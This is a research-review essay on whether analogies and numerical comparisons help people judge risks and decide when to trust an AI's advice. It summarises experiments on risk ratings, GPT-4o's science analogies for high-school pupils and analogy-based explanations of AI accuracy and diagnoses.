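Medical researchers have tested whether comparisons help people tell a larger risk from a smaller one. In an experiment by Barilli and colleagues, summarised by He and colleagues, people rated a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 900 on a seven-point scale. Some also read an analogy about the odds of drawing a red ball from a jar.

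| Risk | Average rating without the analogy | Average rating with the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 900 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first risk is nine times the second, but people rated the two only 0.4 points apart. The analogy lowered both ratings by one point, so the difference between them stayed the same.

A seven-point scale has no correct rating for a chance of 1 in 100, so the lower ratings are no more or less accurate than the higher ones. They could still change what people do. For example, an overseer might rate the risk that a software update will fail and reject any update rated 3 or higher. With ratings like these, the overseer would reject both updates without the analogy and approve both with it, even though the risks had not changed and the overseer was no better at telling them apart. Likewise, an explanation that raised the acceptance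 rates of good and bad outputs by the same amount would not change the acceptance gap.

To sharpen a judgement, a comparison has to move the ratings of large and small risks further apart, relative to how much people's ratings vary:

discrimination = (average rating of the larger risk − average rating of the smaller risk) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

Ratings can shift for reasons unrelated to analogies. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues) reports seven experiments in which people judged the same probability differently depending on how it was written. For example, "1 in 200" seems larger than "5 in 1,000". In a later study, Pighin and colleagues gave pregnant women a risk of Down syndrome in one of the two formats. Those who saw the "1 in" format rated it 3.57 on average, and the others 3.03. The effect was stronger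 among women with less education and among those in their first pregnancy, but did not depend on how well they had understood the format.

The standard deviation in that study was 1.4. If ratings varied as much in the experiment with the red ball, the discrimination between 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 was about 0.29 standard deviations. If one randomly chosen person were told the risk was 1 in 100 and another were told it was 1 in 900, the first would then give the higher rating only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

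Whether lowering people's worry helps them depends on how worried they already are. A patient who is terrified of a 1 in 900 chance might benefit from worrying less. But *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones, reports that patients often see a high risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate. An analogy that lowered such a patient's rating by another point would make them underestimate the risk even more.

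Some changes of wording do improve judgement. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Larrick and Soll in which people made better decisions about fuel efficiency when they saw gallons per 100 miles instead of miles per gallon. Replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 5 gallons every 100 miles. Going from 25 to 50 saves only 2, though it looks like a bigger improvement. Nautilus quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who explains a million and a billion by turning both into seconds: a million seconds is nearly 12 days, and a billion is almost 32 years. Both examples put the quantities on one scale, so the reader can compare them directly. If an AI compared one risk to the chance of a puncture and the next to the chance of a lottery win, the overseer would have to work out how the two risks related.

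Context can also reduce the effect of a number's format. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people saw a risk of death as higher when it was given as a number out of 1,000 than as a percentage, but the difference shrank when they had other information to compare it with. Comparisons with other risks appeared to help most with the lowest risks. But when the description of a person's circumstances suggested a different level of risk from the number, participants' answers spread across the whole scale, and some participants evidently gave the description more weight than the number.

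### Numeracy and the difficulty of the problem

Barilli's analogy may have failed because few people draw balls from jars in daily life. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2013) used more familiar comparisons, such as "as a flu vaccine is to flu" and "as a car alarm is to theft". These compare relationships rather than amounts, so they are closer to the analogies used in teaching. A car alarm can go off when there is no thief, much as a medical test can come back positive in a healthy person.

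According to He and colleagues, these analogies improved people's answers to medical problems, but who benefited depended on numeracy, or skill with numbers. The analogies helped people with low numeracy on easy problems and people with high numeracy on difficult ones. The proposed explanation is that an analogy helps when a problem is too hard for people to solve alone but not too hard for them to solve with help.

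Two other experiments that He and colleagues summarise seem to conflict. Pighin and colleagues asked people to distinguish risks of 1 in 5,390, 1 in 770 and 1 in 110, each seven times the one before. Analogies helped people with high numeracy do this, but not people with low numeracy. Keller and colleagues used a risk ladder, a picture that arranges risks from low to high. People with high numeracy could distinguish the risks from the ladder alone, but people with low numeracy could do so only when it also compared the risks with smoking.

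Task difficulty could explain both results. Three bare ratios are hard to picture, and people with low numeracy may have needed more help than an analogy gave them. The ladder had already put the risks in order, which made the task easy enough for the comparison with smoking to help. This is a guess based on three experiments that used different risks and analogies, and none varied difficulty and format together.

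This suggests that one comparison will not suit every overseer. An engineer reading that an update fails once in 770 attempts may need only a comparison with last month's failure rate, while a manager who is less comfortable with figures may need a chart as well. The people who most need help with a number may not be the ones who get the most from an analogy for it.

### Comparisons written by AI

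According to Microsoft's *Perspectives Engine*, Bing and PowerPoint already offer comparisons for large numbers automatically. Generative AI can write comparisons for any figure, but researchers have hardly tested whether they help people understand the figures. *Beyond Numbers* (2024) describes AnalogyMate, which uses generative AI to create comparisons for data. In one study, 80 people saw eight cases, both as raw data and with the system's comparison, and rated, among other things, whether the words and graphics made the data easier to understand.

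Such ratings are judgements of understanding rather than tests of it. The comparisons also came with their own graphics, which may have influenced the ratings. Asking people to find altered figures, as Barrio and colleagues did, would test AI-written comparisons better, especially if some of the comparisons were also wrong. No experiment since 2025 appears to have tried this.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) evaluated how well language models put risks into words and, as its title indicates, found them consistent but miscalibrated, so an AI that always used "unlikely" for the same probability could still give a misleading idea of it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 people on warnings about using AI for health questions. Its design separates a change in people's general attitude to AI from better judgement about when to use it, which is the distinction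 between shifting and sharpening. However, its warnings explain the risks of AI directly, without comparing them to anything in daily life.

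## Analogies written by GPT-4o for high-school students

Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, ran a controlled experiment at a Chinese high school on science analogies written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested the pupils and also asked how sure they were. There is no such experiment on AI-written comparisons for numbers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its error rates are a poor guide to current AI, but the findings on how pupils used its analogies are less likely to be outdated.

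### Four kinds of error

The researchers took ten concepts from physics and biology textbooks and had GPT-4o write three analogies for each. They told it to compare each concept to something pupils knew well, with relations that closely matched those in the concept. Three of the researchers then independently looked for errors, which they sorted into four kinds. They judged 16 of the 30 analogies correct.

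| Kind of error | What goes wrong | First attempt (30 analogies) | Stricter instructions (30) | GPT-4o's own choice (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible objects | Everyday things do what they could not do in reality | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| Poor match | The analogy misrepresents the concept | 23% | 23% | 20% |
| Confused roles | The same thing has different roles at different points | 23% | 17% | 20% |
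| Contradiction | The text contradicts itself | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| None | The analogy is correct | 53% | 53% | 60% |

One analogy could contain several errors, as GPT-4o's analogy for nuclear fission did. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these can split further nuclei. GPT-4o compared this to cutting a watermelon. The knife is the neutron, the juice is the energy, and the seeds are the new neutrons, which fly off and cause other watermelons to be cut. The analogy uses both a knife and seeds to represent neutrons, and real seeds can't cause watermelons to be cut.

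A reader who knows no physics could notice both of these faults, because one concerns watermelons and the other is an inconsistency in the text. A poor match is harder to catch, because the reader must understand the target concept to see that the analogy misrepresents it.

The researchers added four rules to the instructions to prevent these errors, but the number of correct analogies stayed at 16 of 30. They then had GPT-4o choose the best of its three attempts at each concept, and six of its ten choices were correct analogies. Choosing at random would have produced 5.3 on average, so GPT-4o's judgement added less than one correct analogy. A seventh choice was accurate but was an example rather than an analogy, because it explained the Doppler effect (the change in pitch as a source of sound passes by) with a passing ambulance.

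All five chosen biology analogies were correct, but three of the five physics analogies were wrong. A physics teacher at the school blamed the errors on trying to match every feature of a concept to something familiar. Falling dominoes are a good comparison for a chain reaction, for instance, but nothing in daily life corresponds to mass turning into energy.

### A test with the textbook at hand

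In the experiment, 49 first-year pupils aged 15 to 17 answered 20 multiple-choice questions on four concepts they had not yet studied. The two biology concepts, the immune response and blood sugar regulation, had correct analogies. The two physics concepts were nuclear fission and fusion, which had the watermelon analogy, and wave-particle duality, which means that light behaves both as a wave and as a stream of particles. GPT-4o had compared this duality to an imaginary fairground ride that is both a slide and a trampoline, an analogy the researchers considered correct but fanciful.

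The researchers randomly gave about half of the pupils the textbook's explanations and the rest the same explanations with GPT-4o's analogies printed before them. Pupils had 25 minutes and rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. After the researchers removed five answer papers with more than five blank answers, 22 remained in each group.

| | Textbook only | Textbook and analogies | Difference |
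|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions correct | 40% | 48% | 8 points (p = .042) |
| Physics questions correct | 74% | 77% | 3 points, not significant |
| Confidence in biology | 2.41 | 2.98 | 0.57, significant |
| Confidence in physics | 3.02 | 3.46 | 0.44, significant |

All four pupils interviewed from the analogy group thought the usefulness of the analogies depended on the subject. They said the physics explanations were short enough to follow without help, but the biology explanations were long. One pupil said the analogies helped to "get an overview and quickly identify key terms". A short plain summary might have helped in the same way, but no group received one.

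The quality of the analogies may matter more than the subject. Each of the three correct analogies, including the fairground ride, was associated with a gain of seven or eight points on its topic. Scores fell by two points on fission, which had the faulty watermelon analogy. The physics average therefore combines this drop with a gain about as large as those in biology. Fission scores also had limited room to improve, because every pupil in both groups answered two of the five questions correctly.

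None of these differences is secure. The paper makes six main comparisons, of scores and of confidence, each for biology, physics and the two together. A strict correction for six comparisons (the Bonferroni method) requires a p-value below about .008, and the smallest of the six is .014. This correction is harsh because the comparisons overlap, but the p-value of .042 for the biology scores is weak evidence even without it. With 22 pupils in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a useful gain in physics.

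### Confidence that barely tracked accuracy

Confidence rose more consistently than scores. Of the four topics, wave-particle duality had the clearest rise in confidence (p = .025), but its improvement in scores was not significant. On one question about blood sugar, pupils with the analogy were significantly more confident, but only one more of them got it right. In the reading experiments with longer texts, by contrast, analogies hardly changed students' predictions of their scores.

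Shao and colleagues call this overconfidence. But a confidence rating from 1 to 5 can't be subtracted from a test score, so the experiment doesn't show how far pupils overestimated themselves. Pupils given biology analogies also had some reason to feel more confident, since they scored higher. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger in physics, where confidence rose by 11% of the scale's range and scores rose by three points.

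The researchers also calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation based on whether the more confident of two pupils also had the higher score. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 in each group and on each topic. Tau compares pupils with one another, so it does not measure relative accuracy, but it is relevant to deciding whose approvals to recheck. If reviewers are like these pupils, a manager who rechecked only the least confident reviewers' approvals would do little better than one who rechecked approvals at random. The correlation was as weak in the group without analogies, so the analogies did not cause the problem.

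### A correct analogy with a step missing

GPT-4o compared the immune system to a city's police and security services. According to the textbook, some cells, such as B cells, recognise antigens, the foreign substances that set off an immune response. Plasma cells then release antibodies that eliminate them. The researchers found no error in the analogy, but it included only the release of antibodies and omitted the recognition of antigens.

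On the question that depended on this step, the analogy group scored 27 points lower than the group with only the textbook, a difference of six pupils. Their wrong answers suggest that some pupils in the analogy group believed plasma cells recognise antigens. They had probably assigned the missing step to the only cells they remembered from the analogy.

The answer was in the textbook explanation they had been given, but two of the four pupils interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first, answered the question, and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. Some pupils noticed that the watermelon analogy was wrong because flying seeds that cut fruit are odd, but an analogy that is only missing a step has nothing odd in it to alert them.

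The 27-point drop could be chance (p = .116). Each group did better than the other on some of the 20 questions, and one or two differences this large would not be surprising even if the analogies had no effect. On two other questions about the immune response, the analogy group scored 32 points higher (p = .067). The explanation is plausible because the wrong answers, the gap in the analogy and the pupils' account of their own reading are consistent with one another.

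The desk analogy similarly omits that the original price stays in the database. The reviewer also has a more exact source to consult, the code. If pupils did not look back at a page in front of them, a reviewer may be even less likely to open code they find hard to read. But the pupils had about 75 seconds per question and nothing depended on their answers, whereas a reviewer may have more time and will be responsible for a bad approval.

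A more important difference between the tasks is that the pupils answered questions someone else had chosen, one of which happened to be about the missing step, while an overseer has to think of that question. The pupils also never had to accept or reject a piece of work, so the experiment doesn't measure an acceptance gap. It shows how a beginner may use an AI's analogy when a better source is available, but not whether the analogy would help or hinder the beginner in catching the AI's mistakes.

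### Teachers who chose and edited the analogies

Shao and colleagues concluded that pupils should not yet study alone with such analogies, and next tested them in lessons led by teachers. A physics teacher and a biology teacher taught the same two classes of 25 pupils for a week, using GPT-4o's analogies in one class and teaching their usual lessons in the other. Of the 13 analogies they received, the teachers used three as GPT-4o had written them, used three others after editing them, and left out seven.

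Some changes just made an analogy more familiar, as when the physics teacher replaced jigsaw pieces with screen pixels. Others prevented a false inference. GPT-4o had compared catalysis, in which proteins speed up chemical reactions, to a high-speed lift. The biology teacher rejected this because a lift also carries people, and pupils might confuse catalysis with the transport of substances, another job that proteins do. Nothing in the analogy was false, and a pupil could not have foreseen the confusion.

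The biology teacher also rejected a comparison between joining amino acids and mixing building materials, but it led to a better one. Connecting three classrooms in a row requires knocking down two walls, just as linking three amino acids removes two water molecules. This analogy covers less than a comparison to a whole building would, but it matches the number of water molecules lost.

Both teachers thought the class with analogies did better. The physics teacher reported that it scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment, and explained that the other class had confused average with instantaneous velocity on the two hardest questions. The analogy compared these to a film and a snapshot. If all ten questions carried equal marks, those two could explain a gap of 20 percentage points only if almost everyone in the class with analogies got both right and almost everyone in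 the other class got both wrong. Either the gap was smaller than 20 percentage points, for instance because 20% was relative to the other class's score, or the classes also differed on other questions.

In biology, most pupils in the analogy class could summarise what proteins do, while many in the other class copied phrases from the textbook. The teacher saw no clear difference on simpler topics, such as how proteins lose their shape.

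These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Only one class used the analogies and only one went without, so any other difference between the classes could explain the results, although their entrance exam scores were similar. The teachers knew which class had the analogies, were interested in AI from the start, and reported the results themselves. Nobody measured the pupils' confidence. The results also reflect the teachers' judgement as much as GPT-4o's writing, because the teachers discarded more than half of the analogies.

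Six teachers from five schools later used GPT-4o for a week through a tool the researchers had built, and generated 141 analogies. On average, the teachers marked about 38% as useless and 27% as useful without changes. The rest needed work or only gave them an idea. An overseer who reads an AI's analogy directly has nobody to screen it first.

### What other trials measured

Few other trials with learners tested understanding. In *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 60 adults into two groups to learn about two AI methods. One group read material from a free online course, which contained some general analogies. The other read material with analogies that GPT-4 had tailored to each person's knowledge and interests.

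Test scores rose by 2.64 points with the course material and 2.56 with the personalised analogies, so personalising the analogies brought no extra gain. Yet readers of the personalised analogies said they grasped the concepts more quickly and felt more confident explaining them to someone else. This resembles the Chinese pupils' physics results, in which confidence rose but scores hardly did.

The participants also wrote explanations of the concepts, which experts scored. Those with personalised analogies improved more in understanding (by 1.76 points versus 1.07) and in applying the ideas (1.84 versus 0.72), but slightly less in accuracy (0.87 versus 1.04). The paper reports no significance test for these differences. Its statistics also appear to contain a mistake, because the test gains of 2.64 and 2.56 match the t-values printed beside them except for the sign. The trial is therefore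 weak evidence in either direction.

Ye and Wu (2025), in *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, also measured understanding, using multiple-choice questions after an AI tutor had taught a concept by analogy. They report a notable improvement, but their method allows for simulated learners as well as real ones, and an improvement in a simulated learner would not show that a person had understood the concept.

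Other studies recorded only students' opinions. In *Like a Nesting Doll* by Bernstein, Denny and colleagues (2024), first-year students used ChatGPT to write analogies for recursion, a programming technique in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of that problem. The students enjoyed the exercise and said they understood recursion better, but the researchers did not test whether they did. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) cautions that surveys in which students call AI-written analogies accurate and useful show how students perceive the analogies, but not whether they learned from them.

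Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, measured how often people and AI use analogies, but not understanding or preference. In an American university course, 839 students explained a graph of the energy between two atoms as if to a seven-year-old, then asked an AI to do the same. Of the students' explanations, 323 contained an analogy, compared with 806 of the AI's. An overseer who asks an AI for a simple explanation can therefore expect an analogy, though asking it to explain something to a child probably makes one more likely.

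One of GPT-4o's explanations described two friends playing tug-of-war who feel happiest at a certain distance, but it didn't explain why they would stop moving closer. Atoms stop because they repel each other at short range, which is half of what the graph shows. As with the immune system, the analogy sounds complete even though it leaves out this repulsion.

### How well newer models write and judge analogies

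Newer models are better at matching the corresponding parts of two systems. Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, gave 12 models shuffled lists of parts, such as oxygen, lungs and breathing muscles from the body, and fuel, combustion chamber and piston from an engine. A model got credit for an analogy only if it matched every pair correctly. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 managed this for 62% of the analogies and people for 86%. The best of the 12, Grok-4-Fast, reached 78%. All 12 date from 2024 or 2025, and many are small, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

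Writing a sound analogy is harder than matching parts that someone else has listed. When the models proposed their own bases, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the results on a scale of 1 to 3. The first base that each model suggested scored an average of 2.46 for whether the comparison made intuitive sense, but only 1.84 for whether its parts corresponded. This is a problem for overseers, who can judge for themselves whether a comparison makes intuitive sense but often can't tell whether its parts correspond.

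A second AI could in principle check the mapping for them, but Claude's mapping scores correlated only weakly with those of seven graduate students (0.34 on average). The students also agreed less with one another about mapping than about anything else. Claude did better at ranking three analogies for the same concept, and its rankings agreed significantly with those of six of the seven students. On this evidence, an AI judge is more useful for choosing the better of two analogies than for confirming that one is sound.

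*ANVIL* (Noviello, Birillo and Migut, 2026), a system that turns computer science analogies into animations, had a more favourable result. Eleven university teachers rated nine of its analogies and mostly found the mappings strong. GPT-5.2 then judged 50 analogies and passed 92% of them on mapping. GPT-4o wrote all the analogies, so a better model can't explain the gap between this 92% and the 53% at the Chinese high school. The topics were different, and the instructions required a counterpart for every property in the concept's definition.

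The standard was also more lenient. The judge scored each property from 1 (misleading) to 4 (robust), and an analogy passed if the rounded average was at least 3. Suppose the definition of a cache listed four properties, and the desk analogy scored 4 for speed, limited room and holding what people use most, but 1 for keeping separate copies. The average would be 3.25, so the analogy would pass despite its most dangerous fault.

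*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) found that people rated recent models' answers to four-word analogy puzzles, such as "king is to man as queen is to woman", above human answers, mainly because some of the human answers were very poor. Each puzzle contains only one relation, so these ratings reveal little about explanations in which many relations have to hold at once.

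Analogies by 2026 models still have structural faults. In *Flawed but Memorable*, Bernstein and Sibia (2026) showed ten computing students analogies by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, based on each student's own interests. One compared recursion to a badminton rally. Each step of recursion must make the problem smaller, and a student who played badminton objected that a rally doesn't do this. Another analogy compared a list of data to the sea route in the manga *One Piece*. The same student, a fan of the series, pointed out that the route leads back to the first island, whereas the list has an end.

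The researchers chose the bases from the students' hobbies, so the models could not use others that might fit better. The study can't show how often these models go wrong when their choice of base is not restricted, and it did not test learning. It does show that, to find the faults, people had to know the base well enough to see what really happens in it and the target well enough to know which relations mattered.

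Personal relevance had no consistent effect on how carefully students checked the analogies. One student admitted to being less critical of an analogy because the AI had tailored it to them, while another trusted the tailored analogies less for the same reason. All ten students had already passed a course on the concepts, so they could check both sides of the comparison, unlike the reviewer in the cache example, who can check only the office.

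## Analogies used to explain an AI's accuracy and its diagnoses

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have come closest to testing analogies on people who must decide whether an AI is right. In their experiments, people without special training judged loan applications or pictures of skin lesions, saw an AI's advice, and chose whether to follow it. Some participants also read analogies.

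### As reliable as a five-day weather forecast

People often reject advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. Gaole He and colleagues wanted to know whether this happens because people don't understand what an AI's stated accuracy means. They gave 281 online participants ten loan applications, with details such as income and credit history. For each application, participants first decided alone whether to grant the loan, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned a bonus of ten pence for every correct decision.

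In the study, 87 people saw only the AI's recommendation, and another 92 also read that the AI was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the percentage and an analogy for it. Depending on the person, the analogy was that the AI was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast, as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or as reliable as French trains are at running on time.

The researchers measured reliance in several ways. Suppose the AI is right about seven of the ten applications, and a participant at first agrees with it on five, three of them correctly. On the other five, the AI is right four times and the participant once. The participant then switches to the AI's answer in two of the four cases where the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in the one case where they are right.

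| Measure | What it counts | This participant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's advice | 7 of 10 |
| Switch fraction | Disagreements in which the person switched to the advice | 2 of 5 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Disagreements that ended in a correct decision | 3 of 5 |
| Relative positive AI reliance | Wrong first answers that the person gave up when the AI was right | 2 of 4 |
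| Relative positive self-reliance | Correct first answers that the person kept when the AI was wrong | 1 of 1 |

This participant has a perfect score for self-reliance but accepted two of the AI's three wrong recommendations. The last four measures exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they miss the mistakes that both make. The acceptance gap includes those cases. Here it is only 5 points, because the participant accepted five of seven right recommendations (71.4%) and two of three wrong ones (66.7%).

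In the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the five measures or in their reported trust in the AI. Within the analogy group, people most familiar with the weather forecast, the vaccine or the trains rated their understanding of the AI at 3.39 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for those least familiar. But higher ratings were not associated with better reliance on the AI.

The analogy group also made fewer correct decisions, 48% compared with 54% for people who saw only the recommendation and 55% for those who saw the percentage. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003), but it is unclear why the analogy group did worse, since all three groups handled disagreements with the AI about equally well. Overall accuracy also depends on the answers people gave before they saw the advice, and the paper does not compare those answers between groups.

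Across all groups, about half of participants' mistakes came from following wrong advice and half from rejecting right advice. Since the AI was right on 70% of applications, participants accepted roughly 65% of its right recommendations and 79% of its wrong ones, an acceptance gap of about −14 points. This is probably because the applications were hard to judge. In a pilot without any AI, 20 people got only 43% of them right, which is worse than chance. People whose first impression is usually wrong will tend to agree with an AI when it is wrong too. A participant who followed every recommendation would have got 70% right.

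A second experiment, with 248 new participants, tested whether the choice of analogy mattered. Each participant judged twelve applications, four with each analogy. They knew far less about French trains (1.70 on a six-point scale) than about the forecast (5.08) or the vaccine (4.65), but no measure of reliance differed between the three. A more familiar analogy therefore did not help, but the experiment does not show how people would have done without analogies, because everyone read them.

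Participants' comments from the first experiment show that people's existing opinions of an analogy's base can affect how they respond to the analogy. One person found it ironic that a forecast was used to illustrate 75% accuracy, because they thought forecasts were wrong most of the time. Another distrusted the comparison to French trains because they believed the trains were highly efficient. Of the 57 people who disliked the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough without them.

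### People who think they can do better than the AI

He and colleagues suggest that participants understood the 75% well enough but thought they could do better themselves. A simple model of the decision, which the computer scientist Q. Vera Liao presents in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, shows why this would matter. Let Pₘ be a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, Pₕ their estimate of the chance that they are right themselves, R the reward for a correct decision and L the loss from a wrong one. The expected value of each choice is:

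following the AI: PₘR − (1 − Pₘ)L
keeping one's own answer: PₕR − (1 − Pₕ)L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (Pₘ − Pₕ)(R + L), so a person should follow the AI whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are, however much is at stake. Someone who reads that the AI is 75% accurate but believes they judge loans correctly 80% of the time will keep their own answer. A clearer explanation of the AI's accuracy would not change this, because the person is wrong about their own accuracy.

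The researchers did not ask participants in the loan experiments how well they thought they had done, so this explanation is still a guess for those experiments. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested the idea on 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's help. Those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate but did not significantly improve their reliance overall. It made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because they now felt superior to the AI.

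The analogy may also have made people more cautious. One participant wrote that even experts cannot be certain about the weather, and that this had helped in deciding whether to take the AI's advice. People could read the comparison as a reminder that the AI is usually right or that it is sometimes wrong, and with this AI and these applications, the second reading would have cost them money.

### A system's accuracy and a single answer

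Even a participant who fully understood the 75% figure and had a realistic view of their own skill would not have known which recommendations were wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the cache example receives 20 software changes, 15 right and 5 wrong, from an AI that is "about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast". The comparison applies equally to all 20, so if the reviewer can't judge the code, the best response is to treat every change alike, which gives an acceptance gap of zero.

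Knowing an AI's general accuracy can still help an overseer set the right threshold for rejecting outputs, but it cannot improve their sensitivity. Liao cites the loan study for a similar conclusion, that a performance figure does not help people tell an AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

To catch an AI's errors, people need information that varies from one answer to the next. In an experiment in *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025), people judged which colour had the most dots in a moving display, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence in it. Four of the five AI assistants were right 66% of the time, but their confidence ratings ranged from useless to almost perfect at separating right answers from wrong ones. An analogy for "66% accurate" would describe all four equally well, although only some of them gave people a way to catch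 errors.

An AI's confidence scores for single answers also have limits. Liao cites research in which people relied more on an AI when it was more certain, but gained little when they and the AI were unsure about the same cases. Liao and colleagues proposed using analogies to explain these scores, which are harder to interpret than overall accuracy.

### What makes an analogy seem helpful

An analogy can also explain why an AI gave a particular answer. In *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022), the Delft researchers looked for a way to produce many such analogies. They showed 100 online workers pictures of food or rooms in which an AI had picked out certain objects. The workers explained how each object related to the AI's conclusion by filling in the blanks in set phrases such as "This is like … is definitely a sign of …". One explained that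 chocolate and ice cream are a definite sign of high-calorie food, just as a duvet is a definite sign of a bed.

The workers produced 600 analogies, and five experts with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning rated about half of them. The table shows the average ratings for factually correct analogies, and how closely each quality correlated with the experts' ratings of helpfulness.

| Quality | Average rating (out of 5) | Correlation with helpfulness |
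|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the things compared | 4.19 | 0.31 |
| Simplicity | 4.11 | 0.47 |
| Usefulness in other contexts | 3.52 | 0.45 |
| Similarity of the relations | 3.01 | 0.37 |
| Structural correspondence | 2.66 | 0.19 |

Structural correspondence is how well the properties of the things in an analogy's base match those of the things in its target. The experts gave their lowest ratings to this and to similarity of the relations, the two qualities closest to what structure-mapping theory requires. Structural correspondence was also the quality least related to how helpful an analogy seemed. Readers who choose analogies that feel helpful may therefore end up with simple ones that match poorly.

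This is only suggestive, because the experts agreed so little. Their agreement was 0.14 for helpfulness, 0.15 for structural correspondence and 0.03 for familiarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One worker had written that lemons are seldom found in high-calorie food, "similar to how having hair is irrelevant for recognising a human". All five experts considered this factually correct, but their ratings for helpfulness were 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1. Another analogy got full marks for structural correspondence although it called an echocardiogram (a heart scan) a definite sign of a pulse oximeter (a device that measures oxygen in the blood).

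When ratings are this unreliable, any true link between two qualities looks weaker than it is. A generous expert may also give high marks for everything, which makes the qualities look more closely linked than they are. The experts needed little help to understand that chocolate is fattening, and nobody tested whether the analogies that seemed helpful improved anyone's understanding.

### Skin lesions and birds' beaks

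He, Balayn and colleagues then tried the analogies on a harder task in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (2024). They asked 280 online participants to decide whether each of 14 pictures showed a malignant or benign skin lesion. As with the loans, people answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. The AI was right about 10 of the pictures (71%). In a pilot, 17 people without the AI got 59% right.

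The AI based its diagnosis on eight visual features that doctors use, such as streaks, dots or a bluish-white veil. To see whether people learned from the explanations, the researchers replaced revealing words like "irregular" in the features' names with "type 1" or "type 2". They then divided participants into five groups. One saw only the AI's advice. The others also saw an explanation:

- a short note, such as "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence"
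- a plain sentence, which stated that type 1 streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence points to a benign lesion
- the same plain sentence, followed by an analogy: "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird"
- the plain sentence, with a button that brought up the analogy.

Few studies of analogies include such a clean comparison. The plain-sentence group and the analogy group read explanations that differed only in the analogy, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from it.

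| | Advice only | Short note | Plain sentence | Sentence and analogy | Analogy on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 55 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 62 |
| Score for matching features to diagnoses (0 to 1) | – | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 63% | 64% | 65% | 62% | 63% |
| Wrong first answers given up when the AI was right | 53% | 49% | 70% | 54% | 58% |
| Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 32% | 48% | 35% | 39% | 43% |
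| Mental demand (−7 to 7) | −0.02 | 2.05 | 2.62 | 2.13 | 2.95 |
| Minutes for all 14 pictures | 7.7 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 11.0 |

The analogies did not improve understanding. After the last picture, participants selected the features that indicate each diagnosis, and the groups did not differ significantly. All the explanations made the task slower and more demanding than advice alone, but adding the analogy to the plain sentence did not slow participants further or make the task significantly more demanding.

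The clearest effect was on people who started with a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. They switched to the AI's answer 70% of the time with the plain sentence but only 54% of the time with the analogy, about as often as people who had no explanation. The difference across the five groups was barely significant at the researchers' strict threshold (p = .012, threshold .0125). People who had the analogy were slightly better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be chance. This looks more like a general reluctance to switch than poorer judgement about when to switch, but the experiment can't confirm that.

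Participants' comments may help explain this result. Only about a quarter of those who always saw the analogies found them helpful, compared with about half of those who could ask for them. Many who found them unhelpful could not connect the birds with the lesions or thought the analogies made no sense, and one compared them to being told that water is wet. He and colleagues suggest that people who find an explanation implausible may doubt the advice that comes with it.

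The analogies were also a poor match for the task. The AI calculated how much each feature contributed to its diagnosis, and a large contribution produced the word "definitely", regardless of how reliably the feature indicates cancer. A beak, however, is an almost certain sign of a bird. A reader who assumed the streaks were just as reliable a sign would have trusted an AI that was wrong about 4 of the 14 pictures.

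The beak comparison could not expose those mistakes either, because beaks would still be a sign of birds if the AI overlooked streaks or gave them too much weight. To catch the error, participants had to look for the streaks in the picture, and the analogy did not help them do that. The researchers had drawn each analogy at random from a pool of 37, after selecting for correct grammar, true statements and simplicity, but not for structural correspondence.

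### Accepting right and wrong diagnoses alike

Results for each picture, with all five groups combined, show how little the participants could tell good advice from bad:

| | 10 pictures the AI got right | 4 pictures the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI before seeing its advice | 56% | 60% |
| Agreed with the AI afterwards | 80% | 78% |
| Confidence before the advice (−2 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
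| Confidence after the advice | 0.54 | 0.50 |

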